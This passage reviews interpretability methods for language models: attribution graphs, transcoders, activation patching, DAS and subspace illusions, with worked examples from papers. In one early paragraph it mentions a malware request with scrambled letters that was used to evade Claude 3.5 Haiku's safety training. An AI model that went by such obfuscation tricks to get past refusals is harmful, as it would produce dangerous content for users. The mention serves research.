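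The construction makes the remaining computation simple enough to trace, because the only nonlinear step left is the threshold at which each feature becomes active. Before that threshold, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the errors. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph, with features as nodes and direct contributions as edges. Each error term is a constant, so its error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

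Error nodes measure how much of the computation the graph leaves unexplained. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", features linked 61% of the influence on the answer to the words of the prompt when the graph used a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% when it used a separate transcoder for each layer. Error nodes dominate the graphs for some prompts. One such prompt was a request for malware with its letters scrambled to evade the safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

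Frozen attention hides a different part of the computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "(B)" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows information moving from option B to the answer. It doesn't show why the model attended to that option, which is the interesting part of the computation.

### Perturbing both models

Since the outputs agree by construction, Ameisen and colleagues test the mechanism by making the same change in the original network and in the local replacement model. They then compare the effects at later layers. If the change alters a later state by $\delta_M$ in the original and by $\delta_R$ in the replacement, the two measures are

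$$\cos(\delta_M, \delta_R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\lVert \delta_R - \delta_M \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta_M \rVert^2}.$$

They made three kinds of change, each at a single token position:

- *Upstream features.* They altered a feature in an earlier layer and let the effect reach later ones. They regard this as the most natural of the three.
- *Encoder directions.* They added the vector to which some feature responds most strongly. The replacement model is especially sensitive to these directions.
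- *Random directions.* They added a random vector, which may fall mostly in dimensions that the network hardly uses.

They report a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4 one layer after the change. Broken down by type of change and starting layer, the similarity is around 0.6 to 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle have a normalised error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. So the replacement model gets the size of the effect roughly right at that layer, and most of the error is in the effect's direction.

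The agreement worsens further on. The direction deteriorates gradually, but the size can be badly wrong. Errors in size are worse for larger transcoders, even though these reconstruct the original states better. This suggests that accuracy on natural states is partly separate from responding correctly to changes.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation exaggerates the size of effects. If a change makes a state 1.41 times as long, the original network divides by a correspondingly larger number but the local replacement model doesn't, so the change's effect in the replacement model is 41% too strong. Over several layers, this would greatly exaggerate the effect's size without changing its direction much. Separate transcoders for each layer had broadly similar direction scores. Their normalised error was lower one layer later but grew slightly faster after several layers,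 perhaps because effects have to pass through more transcoders.

A second test measures whether the graph correctly ranks the effects of one feature on another. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and recorded the change in each later feature. They compared the size of these changes with the graph's predicted influence for each pair, summed over all paths between them. The rank correlation was 0.72. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no effect, or the reverse. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the effects, so it would be the same if the graph overstated every effect tenfold. Ameisen and colleagues also discarded the signs of the changes, so the test doesn't show whether the graph distinguishes excitation from inhibition.

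### What the set-up guarantees

Some agreement in these tests is nearly automatic because of how researchers intervene on cross-layer features. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its vector at each one can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original network, the change in layer 2 may cause the change in layer 3. A researcher who adds both vectors then gets the layer-3 change twice, once from the addition and once from the network's response to the layer-2 change.

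Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature altered, and hold them at those values. After the range, the original network runs normally, except that attention stays frozen. A change in layer 2 therefore can't affect the MLP outputs in layer 3 if both layers are in the range.

Iterative patching instead recomputes the features at each layer inside the range, so changing one feature can switch others on or off, an effect that constrained patching suppresses. But it repeatedly converts states into features and back, so the transcoder's errors accumulate, and the knock-on effects are the transcoder's rather than the original network's.

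Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B, B activating C, and C raising the probability of "Rome". With attention frozen, A contributes directly to B through fixed weights, and the graph's edge from A to B is calculated from those same weights. Suppressing A therefore almost has to suppress B. If the patched range ends at the layer where B reads its input, the result is certain. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say the real test is whether C and the output also change as predicted, since those effects have to pass through the original network's MLPs.

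This also affects how to interpret the correlation of 0.72, which came from constrained patching over a feature's own layer and the next two. Some of the pairs must have been directly connected, and for those the agreement was largely guaranteed. Calculating the correlation separately for pairs with only indirect connections would better show how well the graph predicts the original network.

In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also tried several layer ranges and generally reported the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find where a feature acts, but it makes a successful result more likely. Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs more independently. They changed features in the full image model, with attention free to respond, and in several experiments had people label the resulting pictures without knowing which were altered. At a matched budget, features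 chosen from the graph corrected a habitual colour more often than the target feature alone did. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they tended to be active at the same time.

### Negative and oversized features

A transcoder feature's activation is either zero or positive. Yet Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values, because setting them to zero didn't change the output noticeably. When they inserted a feature that was absent from the prompt, they often made it much stronger than it normally gets.

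They think the features they changed were only part of the mechanism. Several features may do nearly the same job, and some of the signal may be in the error nodes, which an intervention on features doesn't change. If the features carry only a third of a signal, deleting them removes a third of it. Setting them to −3 times their usual strength would remove four thirds of it, more than the network contained along that route.

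Suppose a feature has strength $a$ and writes along direction $d$. Multiplying its strength by $m$ changes the state by

$$(m - 1)\,a\,d.$$

Ablation ($m = 0$) removes one unit of $ad$, $m = -1$ removes two, and $m = -5$ removes six. In one example, the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Inhibiting a feature that promoted "A" as the second letter had a minor effect at $m = -1$ and a visible one at $m = -5$. Either the large factor made a small, real effect visible, or it pushed the network into a state where a different mechanism produced the effect. Testing several values in between would help distinguish these explanations, because a real linear effect should grow in proportion to $1 - m$, while an abrupt jump would suggest a different mechanism.

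An arithmetic experiment shows how easily such a result can be over-read. Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95. When Ameisen and colleagues drove the features for the final digit 6 negative, it confidently answered 98, and when they did the same to the features for the final digit 9, it answered 91. The intervention showed that these features affect the last digit much more than the first, but the researchers warn against reading more into the exact numbers. The 98 would fit the model adding the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by that logic the other answer should have been 92.

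### The same output by another route

These tests would be unnecessary if a transcoder that matched every MLP output also had to compute it in the same way. In a note that he describes as very preliminary, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example in which it doesn't. The network to imitate takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

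where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. On random inputs, the transcoder learns just these features. Olah then repeats one input many times in the training data, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The correct method needs three active features on it, one per nonzero coordinate. A sparsity penalty makes it cheaper to learn a single feature that recognises $p$ and outputs the whole answer, such as

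$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2).$$

On $p$ the sum is 3, so the feature has strength 1 and outputs $(1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$, which is exactly right. But suppose we lower $x_1$ from 1 to 0.5, and no other feature is active. The original's first three outputs become $(0.5, 1, 1)$. The sum in the transcoder falls to 2.5, so its outputs become $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. All three fall, although only the first should. The Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that gives the response of each output to each input, shows the difference. For the first three coordinates at $p$, it is

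$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A local replacement model for $p$ would have no error to add at this layer, so the graph would look complete, but it would wrongly attribute each output equally to all three inputs. A small error node therefore doesn't guarantee that a step of the graph is faithful.

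In Olah's experiments, such features formed only when the data included the repeated point $p$ and training penalised active features. Repeating $p$ in 5% of the data was enough. These features are mistakes because the original treats $p$ like any other input. Similar features can be correct in a transcoder trained on a language model, since language models probably do memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should copy that.

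Olah also explains why the problem may be limited. Each transcoder has to match the original's state after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a different method. He compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably make them the same algorithm. A more direct remedy is to add a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians,

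$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. A transcoder could game the penalty with features that have steep slopes but are barely active. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable, because a network that packs many features into few neurons has some slopes that are only side effects of the packing.

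Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians in real language models. They define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose input and output directions both closely match those of one MLP neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, the slopes of neuron features matched the original MLP's much better than those of other features. Their figures for a dictionary of about 32,000 features also imply that about 94% of neuron features had a close match in a second training run of the transcoder, compared with about 9% of other features.

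In many of the transcoders tested, neuron features account for more than half of all feature activity in late layers but very little in early layers. The remaining features often have clear meanings, such as a specific two-word phrase, so they may describe what a state represents without copying how the MLP processes it. Instability between training runs doesn't by itself prove that features are unfaithful, since two different sets of features could describe the same computation equally well. But together with the mismatched slopes, it is a good reason to test those features before relying on them in a circuit.

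### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders weaken Olah's argument that matching every step leaves little room for a different method. A feature that reads the first layer can write part of the tenth layer's output directly, without using anything the layers in between computed. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can turn a multi-step computation into a set of one-step shortcuts.

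The example is a two-layer network that takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1. Its first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer outputs 1 if both are true. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Instead, its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the second layer's output directly. A transcoder trained separately for the second layer used the intermediate results, as the network does.

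The cross-layer transcoder and the original agree on all 16 ordinary inputs, but erasing the two intermediate results can make their outputs differ. The original's second layer then outputs 0, while the cross-layer transcoder still outputs 1 if it did before the erasure.

The paper argues that training favors one feature that writes to several layers over several features that each write to one. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, the penalty for an active feature depends on its strength and on the combined length of everything it writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four features that each write one such vector have lengths adding up to 4. The penalty also levels off for strong features, so once a feature is active, writing to another layer can add almost nothing to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature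 always adds something.

Real language models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The graph from the separate transcoders includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering them made the model say "selling" instead. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder looks like a lookup table, with connections almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer.

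The transcoder's use of a single layer in the toy example matters if the aim is to find out how this network reaches its answer, because the network takes two steps. This answers the objection that a single layer could compute the function. A better objection is that 16 inputs are easy to memorise, whereas a language model has far too many possible inputs for most shortcuts of this kind. Also, nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, so the separate transcoders may have introduced a general mechanism that the model doesn't use there, though the steering result makes that less likely.

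Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that combining layers also has benefits. When their model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark", the separate transcoders produce a chain of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in layer 1, so the graph is much easier to read and doesn't depend on finding every feature in the chain. But in the longer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. If the original model does the same, the shorter graph leaves out part of its computation. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied data and matching every layer's MLP output will limit such differences, but the toy network matched every layer and still skipped a step.

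Researchers could penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, or let it write only to the next few layers. They can also check a suspected shortcut by blocking the intermediate result in the original network. If the network still gives the same answer, it may use the shortcut too. If it doesn't, it probably needs the step that the transcoder skipped, unless the blocked state is so unnatural that it disrupts the later layers for some other reason.

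## When an unnatural state misleads and when it does no harm

Whether an unnatural state misleads depends on how the later layers respond to it and on what the researcher wants to claim.

### Changes that the later layers ignore

The simplest harmless change is one with no effect on anything that follows. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null space of a computation $\psi$, over a set of states $X$, as

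$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for every } x \in X \,\}.$$

Suppose the next step of a network multiplies the state by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first output of $W$ is the first coordinate minus the second, and the second output is the third coordinate. The state (3, 1, 2) therefore gives (2, 2). Adding $v = (100, 100, 0)$ changes the state to (103, 101, 2), which may be far from any state that text produces, but the output is still (2, 2) because $Wv = 0$.

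A residual-stream vector rarely has a direction that has no effect on any later component, because many later components take the vector as input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no such direction. The neurons inside an MLP, by contrast, feed into only one matrix. In GPT-2 small, this matrix maps 3,072 neuron values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output.

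A change in the null space can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate step. In the example, the first coordinate's contribution to the first output rises from 3 to 103 and the second coordinate's falls from −1 to −101, so a researcher who measured them in the altered state would get both badly wrong. The same can happen over several layers. If a shift activates two units equally and a later layer subtracts one from the other, the answer stays the same, but a claim that those units are inactive on such sentences would fail.

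Some changes are harmless for one state but not for another. Grant and colleagues describe a network that uses one variable only through its sign. Suppose two coordinates always rise and fall together, so that (2, 2) and (9, 9) are natural, and the answer depends on the value of the first and the sign of the second. Patching the second coordinate from (2, 2) into (9, 9) gives (9, 2), which never occurs naturally, but the answer doesn't change because the second coordinate is still positive. The patch subtracted 7 from that coordinate, and the same subtraction would turn (2, 2) into (2, -5), which might change the answer.

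Grant and colleagues argue that nobody can list all harmless changes without first specifying the claim being tested. Some experiments deliberately leave the natural states, because the way to confirm that a network ignores a direction is to push its activations along that direction.

### A unit that only the patch switches on

Hidden pathways are the main way in which an unnatural state misleads. Grant and colleagues' example starts from a state of four numbers, which feeds three units:

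$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network outputs "class A" if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The researcher adds the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B state.

| State | $h$ | $(u_1, u_2, u_3)$ | Score |
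|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches flip the answer to class A, so the success rate is 100%. But the patched B1 gets its whole score from $u_3$, which is inactive on all four natural states. The patched B2 relies on $u_1$, as A1 does, but its mechanism also differs slightly from the normal one, because $u_1$ would be zero without the 0.5 left over in $h_4$, a coordinate that is zero in class A.

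Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the patched state onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of the class's natural states. Here the hull is the line segment between A1 and A2, and the nearest point to the patched B1 is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This point scores 0, so the network no longer answers "class A". They take this to confirm that the patch worked only because it produced an unnatural state.

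The test doesn't support that conclusion. The midpoint is the average of class A, but the network doesn't classify it as class A, so even a patch that landed exactly there would fail. Along the segment, the states are $(t, 1-t, 1, 0)$, and the score is positive everywhere except at $t = 0.5$, where the projection happened to land. At $t = 0.6$, for example, the score is 0.05. The projection also sends the patched B2 to the midpoint, so it can't distinguish a patch that works through a hidden pathway from one that works through a familiar unit.

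The underlying problem is that the hull includes more than the natural states. Class A has two natural states, and the hull adds everything between them. Grant and colleagues also suggest checking which ReLU units are active, which works better here because it flags $u_3$. However, that check would pass the patched B2, which has the same active unit as A1.

### Harmless until the context changes

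A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes. They add a third class to the network and a context value $c$ that comes from elsewhere in the input. The scores are now

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + c - 1,$$

and the network chooses the highest, with ties going to the earlier letter. For the patched B1, $u_3 = 0.5$, so $y_A$ and $y_B$ are both 0.25 and $y_C = c - 0.5$. The network answers A, as intended, as long as $c$ is at most 0.75. Above 0.75, it answers C.

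On natural states, $u_3$ is zero and $y_C = c - 1$. Grant and colleagues note that the context would not naturally produce C below $c = 1$. The switch actually comes at 1.25 for A1, B1 and B2, and at 1.5 for A2. So between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched state gives an answer that no natural state would give in the same context. A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see the patch work every time.

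The "harmless" label in Nadaf's library can't rule out a dormant change, because it is based only on a patch's effect on the two responses under test. Grant and colleagues recommend testing patches in many contexts, though they accept that nobody can test every context. With 300 randomly chosen contexts, a researcher has about a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in 1% of contexts, but only about a 26% chance if it occurs in 0.1%.

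### The subspace illusion

Patching a subspace can open a hidden pathway even in a network with no thresholds at all. The example by Makelov and colleagues has three hidden units and copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first unit, called disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, called dormant, would affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the signal.

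With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching $h_3$ gives the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. We can also patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected unit $h_1$ with the dormant unit $h_2$ and leaves out $h_3$. The natural difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

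The patch works perfectly, although $h_3$ still holds the old value. It takes the change in the input from the disconnected unit and writes half of it into the dormant unit, which passes it on. Patching either unit alone would do nothing. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because a researcher could conclude that the network represents $x$ along this direction and uses it there.

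The natural states form the line $(x, 0, x)$, but distance from this line doesn't reveal the problem with the illusory patch. That patch lands 2.45 from the line, while the patch of $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal, lands farther away, at 2.83.

Makelov and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small and the John-and-Mary task to look for the effect in a real model. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name came first, and the name movers in later layers use this signal. The layer-8 MLP sits between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's neuron activations along which a patch would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They then split this direction into a part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero and a part that affects the MLP's output. For comparison, they trained a direction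 in the residual stream after layer 8.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that it ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

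A reduction of 100% would mean that the model favors neither name on average. Patching the direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the model's preference, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens it. Most of this direction's effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part that the output matrix maps to zero, just as in the three-unit network. The residual-stream direction passes a similar test, in which removing the part that the name movers' query matrices map to zero lowers its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

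The illusion was more extreme in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, DAS found directions in MLPs along which patching often made the model give the wrong location for a landmark. Patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect, and patching along the directions no longer had this effect when their disconnected part was removed.

The same arithmetic helps explain why ROME, a fact-editing method by Meng and colleagues, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. ROME changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with interventions along single directions, and these interventions also depended almost completely on the disconnected part. So a successful edit in a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

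### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the label and the test behind it. Several of them had developed DAS. They apply the test to $h_3$, the unit that obviously carries the signal in the three-unit network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into

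$$(0, 0, 1) = \underbrace{(0, -0.4, 0.8)}_{\text{ignored}} + \underbrace{(0, 0.4, 0.2)}_{\text{read}}.$$

They calculate that a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5 when it uses only the part that the output reads. That is 20% of the full change, so the test would reject the correct answer.

This calculation depends on not rescaling the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than 1. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales to this length. They expect rescaling to make the drop larger, but here it removes the drop. With the rescaled vector $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is $3.2 + 1.8 = 5$.

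Their broader point still holds, because the test can't distinguish the two directions. This network's output is a single number, so after rescaling, the illusory direction has the same readable part as $h_3$ and also keeps 100% of its effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction would keep 40% and $h_3$ only 20%, the reverse of what the test should show. The output matrix of GPT-2's MLP reads 768 dimensions, which gives the test more information for distinguishing directions.

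Wu and colleagues also argue that the three-unit network can be described in another way. Let $a$ be the component of the state along the illusory direction, and $b$ the component along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$y = \sqrt{2}\,a - \sqrt{2}\,b + h_3 = x - x + x.$$

In this description, the illusory direction always carries the input, a second direction cancels it, and the patch changes only one of them. The network's behaviour doesn't favour either description. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that rotating the hidden layer can turn the illusory direction into the one that seems to carry the signal. They answer that a real MLP can't rotate freely into the residual stream around it, and that heads and MLPs tend to have different functions, so an explanation should take the boundaries between components into account.

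They also give reasons to doubt that real MLPs contain meaningful directions that cancel almost exactly. They argue that any MLP between two communicating components should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if every one of those MLPs took part in the task. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that DAS had found something the MLP had learned. However, the later layers still had their trained weights, so the result may reflect how those layers really respond.

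Wu and colleagues consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the DAS direction flipped at most 4.2% of predictions, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original prompts right. They report figures around 85% in their own work on another model and interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components share the position signal, so one component can matter without changing the final answer, while three that each removed half of the preference would change it reliably.

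The two groups disagree more about terminology than about what happens in the network. In GPT-2, swapping the layer-8 MLP's whole activation has nearly no effect, which is enough to reject the claim that this MLP normally passes on the order of the names. But the weaker claim that patching this direction can push the model towards the other name is true, and involves no illusion. Wu and colleagues call well-supported cases "evidence of latent causal structure", which is reasonable if "latent" means a response that the network could have but normally doesn't use.

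### Learned patches that do more than the whole state

In both studies of GPT-2's MLPs and residual stream, a single learned direction had a larger effect than the complete activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, a preprint, explain how this can happen. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score, here the log odds of the source answer over the base answer. To first order, patching a change $v$ into the base state has the effect $w^\top v$. If $\Delta$ splits into two perpendicular parts, the effects add up:

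$$w^\top \Delta = w^\top \Delta_1 + w^\top \Delta_2.$$

One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other part moves the output in the opposite direction. In their two-dimensional example, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, so patching the whole state has an effect of 1. The best single direction lies halfway between the two vectors, at 22.5 degrees from each. Patching along it adds about (0.854, 0.354) to the state and has an effect of 1.207. The rest of the change, (0.146, −0.354), has an effect of −0.207.

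The second coordinate moved by 0.354, although it is the same in both runs. This movement causes the larger effect, so the larger effect isn't evidence that the direction isolates the relevant variable more cleanly. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, while patching along the diagonal has an effect of 0.5. This has the same form as the subspace illusion, in which a disconnected coordinate drives a dormant one.

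DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source answer, so it tends to find these directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, DAS typically scores 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as patching the whole state, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code passes two sets of token positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. With the code corrected, DAS still scored higher on all 19 affected tasks at each of the five model sizes they tested.

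To test whether the training objective was responsible, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective. They first worked at the last state before the logits, where patching the whole state always reproduces the source run exactly and changes the output by an amount $T$. DAS trained with cross-entropy had an effect larger than $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, across 14 models. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. When DAS started from the same directions but was trained with a squared error aimed at $T$, its effect was typically within 3% of $T$.

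A training objective that asks for $T$ will naturally tend to produce $T$, so this doesn't prove that the new directions are the ones the network uses. It does show that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on what the training rewarded. The excess is also predictable. For tasks with two possible answers, $w$ and the average $\Delta$ were typically 79.7 degrees apart. If all pairs share the same gradient direction, the largest effect that one direction can have is

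$$\frac{T}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

which is about $3.3\,T$ at that angle. Nobody has to train anything to calculate it.

Earlier in the network, patching a single word's state doesn't necessarily produce $T$, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured its effect directly at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six smaller models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of them. The table gives examples, with effects as multiples of $T$, from a small Qwen model that completes a movie review with "great" or "terrible". They also tried patching the whole state together with another region of the sentence, to make its effect as large as possible.

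| Patched state | Whole state | DAS | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Last state before the logits | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At 4,630 places, the whole state had no significant positive effect, even with this extra chance, but DAS found a significant effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of $0.04\,T$, but one in ten exceeded $0.43\,T$. Using a squared error with target $T$ didn't help, and produced an effect at 4,354 of the same places. When the target was instead the whole state's own effect at each place, the learned effects stayed close to it.

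Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned one. This takes little compute and would have flagged the MLP direction in GPT-2. But whole-state patching is an imperfect reference, since it also mixes two runs when it changes only part of a layer. In one Pythia model, patching the states at two words moved the output by about 120% of $T$, more than changing the entire input did. The comparison also measures only the size of an effect, not whether a direction is the right one. The illusory direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, while the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%).

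### Why an ordinary-sized patch can still do this

None of these effects requires an unusually large change. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the patch $dd^\top\Delta$ has length $|d^\top\Delta|$, which is never more than the length of $\Delta$. In the three-unit network, the illusory patch is only half as long as the natural difference between the two runs. It's unusual because it points partly along a coordinate that the inputs don't change, so checking its size wouldn't reveal the problem.

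Attention can make the effect of such a patch large. A head gives each earlier position a score, and softmax converts the scores into weights. Let $a$ be the gradient of one position's score with respect to the state there, and suppose $a$ is perpendicular to $\Delta$. To first order, patching the whole state then leaves the score unchanged, but patching only along the direction halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$ raises it by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert$, even though this patch is 71% as long as $\Delta$. If the patch adds 6 to the score of a position that had 1% of the head's attention weight, that weight rises to about 80%. The head then copies information mostly from a position to which it gives almost no weight in either the base run or the source run.

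Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements fit this explanation. When they froze attention at its values from the base run, the total effect of DAS fell by 75% at the places where the whole state had no significant effect. The effects of the whole state, summed over all the places they tested, fell by only 10%. At "cherished" in the movie review, freezing attention removed nearly everything DAS had added. Freezing attention made no difference at the last state, because no attention follows that state.

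Activation plateaus suggest that small shifts in an arbitrary direction often have little effect, but DAS searches specifically for directions that have a large one. To measure how often DAS uses a hidden pathway, Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models. On subject–verb agreement, the share of successful DAS patches that worked mainly through a planted pathway was at most 7% in GPT-2, 17% to 26% in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and 47% to 76% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The models come from different families, so size may not be the reason for the increase.

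In a task about gender, they also prevented DAS from using the subspace that really carried the answer. With three of the types of planted pathway, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, depending on the model. These figures show that DAS will often use a hidden pathway if there is one. They don't show how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models, because the researchers planted these themselves.

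## What agreement on unnatural states shows

The Rome-and-Italy example is small enough to work out what a test on unnatural states can establish. Call its coordinates $a$ (Rome) and $b$ (Italy), and take (0,0) and (1,1) as the only natural states. Suppose the next step of the network computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

and researchers are considering two stand-ins for this step. One outputs $a$, and the other outputs the product $ab$.

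| State | Network | Stand-in $a$ | Stand-in $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), natural | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), natural | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 100) | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Both stand-ins are perfect on the natural states. Because $a$ and $b$ are always equal there, testing them on more ordinary sentences wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

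### The case for unusual states

An unusual state helps choose between candidate explanations only if they predict different outputs for it. Patching $a$ from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run gives (1,0), for which the product predicts 0 and the other stand-in predicts 1. The network outputs 0, which rules out the other stand-in. Patching $a$ in the opposite direction gives (0,1), for which the network and both stand-ins output 0, so that test would not have distinguished the stand-ins.

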